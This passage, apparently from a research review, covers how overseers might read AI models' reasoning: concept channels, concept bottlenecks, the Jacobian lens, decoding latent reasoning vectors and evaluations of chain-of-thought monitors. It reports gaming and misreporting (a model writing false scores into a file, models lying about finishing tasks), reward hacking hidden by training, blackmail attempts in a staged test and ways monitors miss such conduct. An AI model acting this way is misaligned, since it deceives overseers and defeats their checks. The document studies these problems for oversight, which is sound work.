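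The ordinary hidden states also carry information that bypasses the channel, so the model may be using a concept that isn't on the list. In the larger models, no concept list describes what happens in the 18 layers above the head. Still, the ablations suggest that the model uses the inserted vectors, and an incomplete list can be useful. An overseer could act on a suspicious concept without taking the absence of one as proof that nothing is wrong.

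The model also doesn't necessarily use the concepts on the list. The columns in W for 5.8% of the concepts shrank almost to zero, but this is a minor problem because anyone can measure the columns and remove those concepts from the list. But a long column doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, because the vector may have little effect on the layers above.

The method's tests leave the question open. Tack and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that don't call for a long chain of reasoning. Models this small, trained only on web text, could hardly have been tested on anything that does. The results therefore aren't evidence against the channel, but they don't support a claim about the "internal reasoning process" either.

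### How far can the names be trusted?

Tack and colleagues name only the six concepts they steered. Other researchers could name more concepts, but several findings suggest that many of the names would be only approximate.

Some researchers have trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the features of a first one and found that it splits many of them into smaller features. For example, a feature that looks like one famous physicist might be a mixture of "scientist" and "famous person". One name can therefore cover several ideas, and raising that concept may raise all of them.

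A December 2025 study of vision-language models found that most SAE features scored low on interpretability, steerability or both. The proportion may differ for GPT-2, which processes only text. But if GPT-2's SAE dictionary is at all similar, six concepts chosen for a demonstration will look better than six chosen at random.

Madsen and colleagues, like Barez and colleagues, warn that an SAE feature may play no causal part in the computation. CoCoMix partly avoids this problem because it selects features by their estimated effect on GPT-2's prediction. A labelled concept is therefore more likely to have a causal effect, but its label may still be wrong.

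### Models whose output must pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model closes the route around the concepts. It first turns an input x into concept scores c, then computes its answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

A model that identifies birds might score concepts such as "webbed feet" and "long beak", then predict the species from those scores alone. Training uses one loss for the concept scores and another for the answer. If the second step is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and a person can see how much each concept contributed.

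A strict bottleneck, unlike CoCoMix, guarantees that the final prediction depends only on the listed concepts. But it may discard information the task needs, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). This problem is particularly serious for a language model, which has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The concepts "water" and "transport" might make "boat" more likely than "horse", but they don't help to choose between "boat" and "ship".

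Later designs therefore add a second, unnamed pathway for whatever the named concepts miss. Without some restriction, a model could send everything through the unnamed pathway and make no use of the named concepts. Some designs use adversarial training to remove the named concepts' information from the unnamed pathway. Others add a loss that pushes the unnamed vectors to be perpendicular to the named ones, so that the two carry different information.

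Madsen and colleagues gave Steerling-8B both named and unnamed concepts, and chose the named ones before training. Their annotation system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and reduced them to about 33,000 concepts. The researchers then trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. The set of named concepts is about as large as CoCoMix's dictionary, but each concept had a name from the start.

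Just before the output, the hidden state h is a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Multiplying h by W_y, the vector for token y, therefore gives a score that is a sum as well:

score(y) = h · W_y = named · W_y + unnamed · W_y + remainder · W_y

In an invented example, "boat" has a score of 6.0, of which 2.5 comes from "water", 1.5 from "transport", 1.4 from unnamed concepts and 0.6 from the remainder. Deleting "water" lowers the score to exactly 3.5. In a large CoCoMix model, deleting "water" from the concept vector would affect 18 more layers, and finding the result requires running them.

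In the example, the unnamed part still leaves a third of the score for "boat" unexplained. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and base more of each prediction on them and less on the unnamed part. If this continues, the unexplained share should shrink as models grow, although these are the developers' results on their own metrics.

They also report that the bottleneck reduces capability only slightly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because the models differ in many other ways. In more informative scaling experiments, they trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computation and found a small performance penalty that stayed constant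 with scale.

Even a perfect bottleneck at the end of a model leaves its earlier layers unexplained. A reader can see that "water" favoured "boat", but not how the model computed that water was relevant. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) addresses this by placing concepts at several layers of a model for text understanding. However, the model learns these concepts itself, so they don't come with names.

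Bottleneck models also face practical obstacles. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that they often need data with concept labels, and that someone has to choose the concepts. If another language model chooses them, people have to trust that model instead. Organisations that already use a language model may be unwilling to replace it, so *Concept Layers* adds a concept layer to the existing model. It selects the concepts by searching an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts.

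*From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, proposes that developers build concepts into a model instead of looking for them after training. CoCoMix partly does this. It has a concept pathway from the start, but takes its concepts from a model that has already been trained.

### Reading concepts from an unmodified model

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads a hidden state as a list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later. They applied it to existing Claude models and built nothing into them.

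The logit lens treats a middle layer's hidden state as though it came from the last layer, which works poorly in early layers because they represent information differently. The J-lens corrects for the difference with a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian. Each slope measures how much one number in the final hidden state would change if one number in the earlier hidden state rose slightly:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ, over many prompts and all positions t′ from t onward

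lens(hₜ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · hₜ))

Here hₜ is the hidden state at position t after the chosen layer, and h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own J. Multiplying hₜ by J estimates its effect on the final hidden state. The model's usual rescaling step, norm, and its output matrix, W_U, then turn the result into a score for every vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts so that the lens would capture a general disposition to write a word rather than its use in one text. Including later positions lets the lens find words that the model won't write next.

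Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without writing "spider", but the J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers swapped it for "ant". Each word has its own vector in a given layer, and the swap exchanges the amounts of the two vectors in the hidden state. If "spider" were (1, 0, 0) and "ant" were (0, 1, 0), a hidden state of (2.0, 0.1, 5.0) would become (0.1, 2.0, 5.0), and the rest would stay the same. After the swap, the model answered 6.

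Unlike Tack and colleagues, they measured how often such edits worked:

| Test | How often the edit produced the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Swapping the unwritten concept in 50 two-step questions | 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% on Sonnet 4.5, 70% on Opus 4.5 |
| Swapping one concept (such as "France" for "China") across 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192 trials |
| The same swaps at double strength | 101 of 192 trials |

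The second test applied the same edit to several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so different parts of the model apparently use the same representation. Many trials failed, mostly when the original concept was only weakly present. The lens may have caused some of these failures, since the model's representation of a concept may not match the vector for a single word.

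The readable words account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states, but they matter a great deal for some tasks. Removing the ten most active words at each position across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Claude and CoCoMix are very different models, but this result is another reason not to infer much about reasoning from CoCoMix's gains on multiple-choice tests.

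In Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readouts also start to make sense only a little over a third of the way up the model, while the head in the larger CoCoMix models sits a quarter of the way up. If small models followed the same pattern, that head would be too low to catch the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues aren't sure whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them. Training a head at layer 6 might cause concepts to form earlier.

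CoCoMix takes its concepts from SAE features, but in one Claude model, only a small fraction of SAE features lined up with the readable words. The others mostly dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. Such features can help predict the next token, so CoCoMix, which selects concepts by attribution, wouldn't necessarily filter them out.

The J-lens sometimes revealed things that a model hadn't written. During a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file directly. As it wrote the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in the readout. Other researchers had trained a second model to exploit biases in its reward system and to hide this aim. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's answers, even to unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither word.

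They also tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive. The readout included "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed such words from its hidden states, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a review by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He warns that the edit may work partly by stopping the model from writing those words in its reasoning, which could itself change its behavior.

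Nanda replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so they aren't specific to Claude. He expects the J-lens to be good for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour but less good for confirming them. He also expects many false positives and doesn't expect it to flag everything important.

Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that the lens can only show concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. They also warn that it gives only a "bag of concepts". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, which is the problem Chalmers raised with "kill" and "humans".

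A model can carry out well-practised behaviour without relying on the readable words. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" among these words while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but kept writing fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might work the same way, so the researchers don't claim that reading these words is enough to monitor a model.

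### What could an added channel offer beyond this?

Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with GPT-2 to check that the concepts matched. GPT-2 has no concept channel, but they could steer it through an SAE that other researchers had added after training. In their examples, GPT-2 responded to steering about as well as CoCoMix did, and better on the second "phone" prompt. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence that building in a channel makes a model easier to steer.

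The channel also has no clear advantage in compute or labor. Training an SAE for a large model takes a lot of compute, while a CoCoMix model produces its concept list as part of its normal operation. But the J-lens also requires little compute or labor. Nanda reports that it seems to work well with as few as ten prompts of 128 tokens, and its readouts are words, so nobody has to name thousands of features first.

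A channel could still help because it can include concepts that no single token expresses, such as "aggressive tone". It also gives every model trained on the same dictionary the same numbered list of concepts. Concept 23843, for example, concerned site addresses in both GPT-2 and CoCoMix, so researchers could name a concept once and reuse the name after checking that it still fits.

The labels might also keep a model's concepts close to human ones. Nanda doubts that methods based on vocabulary words will keep working on models trained heavily in latent reasoning, because those models' representations may drift away from language. Training on concept labels could counteract this drift, but only while that training continues. If a developer drops the concept loss in a later stage, nothing in that stage rewards the model for keeping each concept's original meaning.

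Tack and colleagues also suggest leaving unsafe concepts out of the labels during pretraining. This seems risky for oversight, because the model could still learn those concepts and represent them in its ordinary hidden states, and the concept list would be less likely to reveal them.

To find out whether the channel adds anything, researchers could train a CoCoMix model and an ordinary model on the same text until both can answer two-step questions. They could then edit the unwritten step with the J-lens in both models, and through the channel in the CoCoMix model. The channel would have an advantage if its edits changed the answers more reliably, or if its list contained steps that the J-lens did not show.

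## Can latent reasoning be turned back into text?

A latent chain of thought leaves no text for an overseer to read, but researchers can try to decode its vectors afterwards. This works fairly well when small models solve school arithmetic problems correctly, but much less well when the answer is wrong or the problem is long. A decoded step also isn't necessarily one that the model used.

### Do the vectors affect the answer?

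An overseer learns little from decoding a vector if the model would have given the same answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that cutting latent reasoning short almost never changed the answers on ProsQA and a similar logic test, PrOntoQA. When they replaced each vector with the average vector for its position, which removes anything specific to the problem, accuracy on the two tests changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* reports a Coconut model that answered directly from the question and was 96.6% accurate without any latent vectors.

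PrOntoQA has a shortcut that may partly explain this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a model can always find the right path through a problem's rules by moving to the category that leads to the most other categories, which it can identify by counting names.

The vectors do matter on GSM8k-Aug, the arithmetic set:

| Model | Share of vectors needed before the answer stops changing (%) | Change in accuracy with average vectors (points) |
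|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69 | −26.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 54 | −31.5 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 23 | −5.8 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 38 | −25.0 |

Models with written reasoning needed 91 to 99% of their steps, so the latent models leave much of their reasoning budget unused even here.

### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the arithmetic vectors with the logit lens and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position. Ten tokens at each of seven positions could fit many calculations, so they wrote a backtracking search that looks for a known solution, starting from the final answer. A step's input numbers must appear at earlier positions than its result, and the solution counts as found only if every step is there. The search ignores operators such as plus and times, which the vectors rarely seem to encode.

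In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took her. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, and its vectors decoded as follows:

| Position | Relevant tokens | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | second, third |
| 2 | 30 | first |
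| 3 | only words such as "whereas" and "plus" | – |
| 4 | 5, 8 | second, third |
| 5 | 40 | first |
| 6 | 30 | second |
| 7 | 70 | first |

Working back from 70, the search finds 40 at position 5 and 30 at position 2. It then finds 5 and 8 just before the 40, and 3 and 10 just before the 30, so the lists contain the whole solution in a workable order. They also contain unused numbers, such as 44 and 300.

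The search found a correct solution in 93% of the problems that this model answered correctly, and in 65 to 71% for the other three models. It could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors, so for a two-step problem it had to find just one intermediate number. When the search could use only numbers from the vectors, the rate was 65% for the GPT-2 Coconut model and 8 to 17% for the others, whose vectors mostly hold intermediate results.

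For wrong answers, the search found a correct solution 24 to 36% of the time. Part of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from how the search works, since it first checks that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. Right answers always pass this check, but only 47 to 56% of wrong ones do, so the search found a correct solution for at least 43% of the wrong answers that passed.

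One of those cases shows why a list of numbers can mislead. Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must work out how much she started with. The model added 40 to 100 and answered 140. Its vectors contain the 40, and the correct answer, 60, appears as a lower-ranked option, but the wrong calculation shows up more strongly. An overseer who looked only for the correct solution would have found it and missed the mistake.

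As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems, and even the best of five was found only 2 to 8% of the time. The top-ten lists evidently aren't long enough to match arbitrary solutions. But these solutions usually have a different final answer, so if the search applied its first check to them too, most would have failed for that reason alone.

Some failures come from the method rather than the model. In one case, the model skipped a step by adding three numbers at once, which is valid but wasn't among the listed solutions. In another, it seemed to store 30% as "30", while the listed solution used 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on how much one could decode.

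### Finding a solution without knowing it

An overseer usually won't have a correct solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, assumes that the highest-ranked whole number at each position is the result of a step. It lists the calculations that could produce this number from numbers in the question and at earlier positions. Then it changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as the calculation predicts.

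In their example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals given out is 10 times what they have together. One of the vectors decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Three changes to the question separate the two:

| Change | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
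| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Forward chaining found and verified a full solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The 67% figure is more informative because the wrong calculation in the example also passes one test. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. On the larger Llama model, Coconut's rate fell by up to 49 points.

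According to the abstract, these results show a verified solution for a majority of correct answers and a minority of wrong ones, although the wording later in the paper is "nearly a majority" for the correct ones. The test covered only 460 of the 1,319 problems because the method works only when the numbers are all different and each fits in one token.

### Are the vectors only placeholders?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reach a much more negative conclusion. They describe Coconut's vectors as "uninterpretable placeholders" and base this on interventions, which are better evidence of what a model uses than decoding is. They worked with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test:

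| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after the swap (%) | Accuracy with Coconut, before and after (%) | Answers changed, written / Coconut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 52.8 / 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 73.1 / 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 62.3 / 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 74.9 / 23.1 |

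In another experiment, researchers altered hidden states so that a harmful request would look harmless to the model. Altering the written reasoning made the two Llama models comply in 50% and 58% of cases, while altering Coconut's vectors did so in 5% and 0%.

These results mostly agree with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to reason in vectors on PrOntoQA before both experiments, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found the vectors unnecessary on that task. The models had not learned to use vectors for MMLU questions, so it isn't surprising that swapping them there had little effect. Zhang and colleagues did not intervene on arithmetic, the one task where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors matter.

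The models also differ in size, which could explain some of the disagreement. Averaging the vectors on arithmetic problems reduced accuracy far less in the Llama-3.2-1B Coconut model than in the GPT-2 one, so still larger Coconut models may rely on their vectors even less. Swapping vectors between arithmetic problems in an 8-billion-parameter model would test this.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. After training on questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time, the model chose C in around 70% of its mistakes, compared with roughly 30% after ordinary training. But they did not report the same test for a model trained to reason in writing, so the biased data may have caused this rather than the vectors.

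Their claim that the vectors are uninterpretable is less well supported than their claim about influence. It rests partly on a plot in which the vectors lie far from the model's vocabulary vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded vectors of the same kind through the model's output matrix, so distance in such a plot doesn't show that a vector is unreadable.

### Readable steps that the model may not use

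The best evidence that decoded numbers can affect a model's answers comes from an experiment on CODI that Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on. A Llama-3.2-1B model solved three-step arithmetic problems, and its third and fifth vectors held the two intermediate results. Replacing either vector with an average vector from problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while using one from problems with a different result lowered it. The researchers then removed the specific numbers from the model's representation of the question, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. The vectors carried usable results, but the model also relied heavily on the question. The intermediate results were just as readable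 in many problems that the model got wrong.

Liang and Pan (2026) tested CODI on longer chains in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* Their task starts with a number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. They trained a small three-layer model on this task and looked for intermediate results such as the 5.

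The logit lens gave the intermediate number an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at all six latent positions. To find out which positions affected the answer, researchers changed the second input and then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker before the first vector brought accuracy back to 100% after the second layer. Restoring it at the first vector recovered around 80% and at the second around 70% in the earlier layers, but restoring it at later vectors recovered nothing. The number was still readable at positions where restoring the hidden state made no difference. The final input never went through the vectors, and the model combined it with the intermediate number only when it answered.

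With three steps, both intermediate numbers were readable, but with four to 31 steps, only the last one or two intermediate numbers were. When the divisor was a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate numbers disappeared from the readout.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information about earlier steps each new step erases. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, whatever came before. About 59% of multipliers from 1 to 49 share a factor with 50 and so erase some information. A model can therefore often get the answer from a rough summary and the last few inputs. With a prime divisor, multiplying by anything except zero erases nothing, so the model has to keep track of every step. So if a step is missing from the decoder's readout, the model may have skipped it.

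Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, checked whether readable steps appear only in models that reason in vectors. They compared Coconut and CODI with a model that has learned pause tokens in place of the vectors, and with a Coconut model whose training stages they had partly mixed up. All were versions of GPT-2 trained on arithmetic:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the vectors or pause tokens removed (%) |
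|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Correct intermediate results were readable more often in the pause-token model than in CODI, but removing the pause tokens lowered its score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for removing CODI's vectors. A model can also calculate at a pause token, so the readable numbers may well come from real computation. But the readability of the steps is evidently a poor guide to how much the answer depends on them. The model with mixed stages even did better without its vectors.

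### Are looped models easier to read?

In a looped model, each loop ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output layers can often decode the loop's result. Ouro is especially easy to decode this way because its training includes predictions from earlier loops, as *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) explains. Huginn's states have to pass through its closing layers before they can be decoded. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the top token at the end of an Ouro loop matched the model's final top token 60 to 92% of the time.

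*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) decodes tokens from eight looped models after every loop. In six of them, 76 to 89% of the answer tokens had settled on their final value in the first loop. Huginn's tokens settled more gradually, with 33% settled after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. This helps show when a token settles, but many tokens are easy to predict from the text before them, and a settled token doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it.

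Following a concept between loops is harder. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tried this with the J-lens. In Ouro, a concept does not survive from one loop to the next, and the model has to derive it again. In Huginn, each fitted lens can read only the one or two loops before the point it was fitted to, so an overseer would need several lenses to follow one token.

An earlier study used the logit lens on Huginn and found no clear latent chain of thought. *Inside the Loop* (2026) suggests that the logit lens may have missed one. It trained small looped models to follow a chain of links from one item to another. The logit lens tracked every link in only one training run per loop count, while probes did so in most runs of the four-link version. Some models also covered several links in one loop, so a loop doesn't necessarily match a step that a person would write.

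Training can make looped models more readable. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that when a model had more facts to store, they became readable only in later loops. In all eight configurations tested, training every loop to predict the answer, with a separate readout for each, made the facts almost fully readable in the first loop.

### Why decoding fails where overseers need it most

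Decoding is weakest when a task is difficult, the model may be wrong, or nobody knows the solution, which is also when an overseer has the most use for it. When the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, the backtracking search found a solution for 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems. For CODI on GPT-2, the rate fell from 85% to 20%. Current reasoning models often write chains far longer than five steps.

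Latent reasoning is also easier to decode in arithmetic than in other tasks. There are few possible operations, each number often fits in one token, and changing the question has a predictable effect on the result. If a coding agent were deciding whether to hide a security flaw, an overseer would have no correct intermediate values to search for and no simple way to calculate how changing the prompt should affect the decision.

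Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that whether a solution can be decoded indicates whether the answer is correct, so a failed search could still be a useful warning. However, hidden states may add little to what a reader can learn from the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether a looped model's answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. A second language model that read only the text did about as well as the probe across questions.

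Coconut and CODI are probably unusually easy to decode because they learn from written solutions. The same weights that produce their vectors have also learned to write steps such as "5 × 8 = 40". Liang and Pan tested this on their 31-step task. Readable intermediate numbers remained when they stopped training CODI's vectors to match the written version, but disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write solutions.

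Reinforcement learning on final answers alone would reward any vectors that led to a correct answer, whether or not they resembled words. A model first trained on text might keep its readable representations for a while, but the reward would not favor them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise warn that their encouraging results may not hold for models with weaker ties to natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

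### Is a decoder's fluent text evidence?

The logit lens produces a rough list of tokens. Barez and colleagues describe more ambitious methods, which use language models to express a hidden state in ordinary sentences without changing the state. Sentences are easier to read, but they make failures harder to notice. When the logit lens doesn't recover a number at a position, it may return an unrelated word such as "whereas". A decoder trained to write equations, like the one in SIM-CoT, will tend to write an equation even if the vector doesn't contain one.

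Researchers can check whether the text depends on the vector by giving the decoder a vector from another problem. If the text stays much the same, it comes mainly from what the decoder learned in training. If the text changes to fit the other problem, the vector contains information about that problem, but the model may not use it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes the same point about the logit lens, so it pairs the lens's readings with interventions.

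To test whether the model uses a decoded step, researchers have to change the vector and see if the answer changes to match. In the CODI experiment with three-step problems, they replaced the fifth vector with one for a different intermediate result. The model then gave the corresponding new answer in a minority of cases, but much more often than it did with a random vector.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that written reasoning isn't always faithful either, though it has still helped researchers catch models exploiting flaws in their rewards. But the model uses its written tokens as input, and swapping them changed more than half of the answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A decoder's text never goes back into the model, so it can be wrong without affecting the answer.

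## How well does monitoring written reasoning work, and where is it weakening?

Overseers already monitor models' written reasoning, so a concept channel would have to compete with that method. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitoring written reasoning works much better than monitoring only a model's actions, provided the model writes enough. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor this way than its predecessor.

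### Three ways to check a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) presents 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In each evaluation, a model does a task and a monitor tries to predict something specific about what the model did. To grade the monitor, the researchers need to know the correct answer, which is difficult when the question is why the model acted as it did. They use three kinds of evaluation to address this problem.

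An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the model's input. For example, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without the hint "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D." If the model picks D much more often with the hint, the hint caused the difference, and a good monitor should find signs of its influence. More realistic versions add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, or a user's opinion to a moral dispute.

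A process evaluation uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one physics problem, a short-lived particle called a muon travels 1,000 metres before it decays, and the model has to work out its speed. Experts listed three valid ways to solve it. A model that gets the speed right almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should be able to find that method in the model's written reasoning.

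In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to determine something that researchers can verify from the result, such as whether a model cheated. Some of the coding tasks are impossible, so a model whose code passes all the tests must have cheated.

### How the score works

Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0 because it never clears an honest run.

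This score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it is suitable for comparing models. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating and clears 99% of honest runs. If half of all runs involve cheating, 99% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1% do, just 50% are correct. A score based on the share of correct alarms would therefore make a better-behaved model look harder to monitor.

Intervention evaluations have to adjust for the chance that the model would have picked D without the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 points, so the monitor gets full credit for detection if it flags at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers.

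This standard is lenient. The model in the example follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, which gives D in another 5% of runs, so the hint is responsible for 80/85 = 94% of the D answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of these and still get the maximum score.

### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

The researchers gave the monitor either the written reasoning alone, the actions alone (tool calls and the final answer), or everything. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions. Monitors that saw everything generally did best.

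Guan and colleagues use the actions-only score to estimate how well overseers could monitor models that stopped reasoning in text. To help with monitoring, a concept channel would therefore have to reveal something that actions don't, and to replace written reasoning it would have to add about as much as the text does.

Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. The researchers trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining computation of the smallest, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, calls the slight loss of capability from choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The smaller model also needs more computation to produce its longer reasoning.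 These results are tentative because the team trained each size only once and one model did not fit the trend.

Asking a model afterwards whether it had used the hint, or done something "sketchy", also helped. The reasoning the model wrote before replying was more useful to the monitor than the reply.

Monitoring worked less well in some cases. In one set of tests, the model's tools were broken, and it could lie just by claiming it had finished the task. Such a lie takes no planning, and some left no trace in the reasoning. Monitors also did very poorly at detecting when a user's opinion had swayed the model's moral judgment. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

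The suite can also miss a narrow change. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning three specific topics, the score fell in only one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect the topics rarely came up in training, so the model had little chance to learn to avoid them. The overall score did drop sharply when they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict.

Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs gave more encouraging results. Monitorability rose early in both and then mostly held steady, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of one. Guan and colleagues concluded that training at that scale did not harm monitorability much, but warned that larger runs might.

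### Text that continues after the answer is settled

Even if a monitor detects what it is meant to detect, the text may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) tested this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, running nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks.

They divided each reasoning trace into steps. After each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability that the model's hidden state assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 30%. They also checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. They counted a step as aligned if both conditions were met or neither was.

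Suppose a trace has five steps, the model commits to an answer at step 2, and the text gives the answer at step 5. Steps 1 and 5 are aligned and the other three aren't, so the alignment is 40%. Alignment averaged 61.9% across models and benchmarks but varied widely by task. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on the logic test PrOntoQA and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA.

The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", where the text continues but the estimate barely changes. They think the model's answer is usually fixed by then and the text only looks like deliberation.

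Two experiments support the idea that much of this text is unnecessary. In the first, cutting a trace off at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This could partly be because confabulated steps come late, so cutting there removes less. In the second, replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it by more.

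It is less clear that the models had settled on their answers early. Cases where a model commits to an answer at least two steps before the text gives it form a separate category, and 85% of confabulated steps occurred without such early commitment. In some mismatches, the correct answer may appear in the text before the model favours it, for instance when a trace lists all the choices. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can miss an early commitment to a wrong one.

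Training can also change the kind of mismatch. The confabulated share was 57.6% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 37.4% in a version trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, but strong disagreement between the internal estimate and the text rose from 7.1% in the first to 28.9% in the second. A monitor designed around one model's mismatches could therefore miss another's.

An overseer therefore can't rely on a reasoning trace to show when a model reached its answer or which steps produced it. A monitor could still catch a plan to cheat, even if the plan appears in a step that doesn't affect the answer.

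### GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its reasoning

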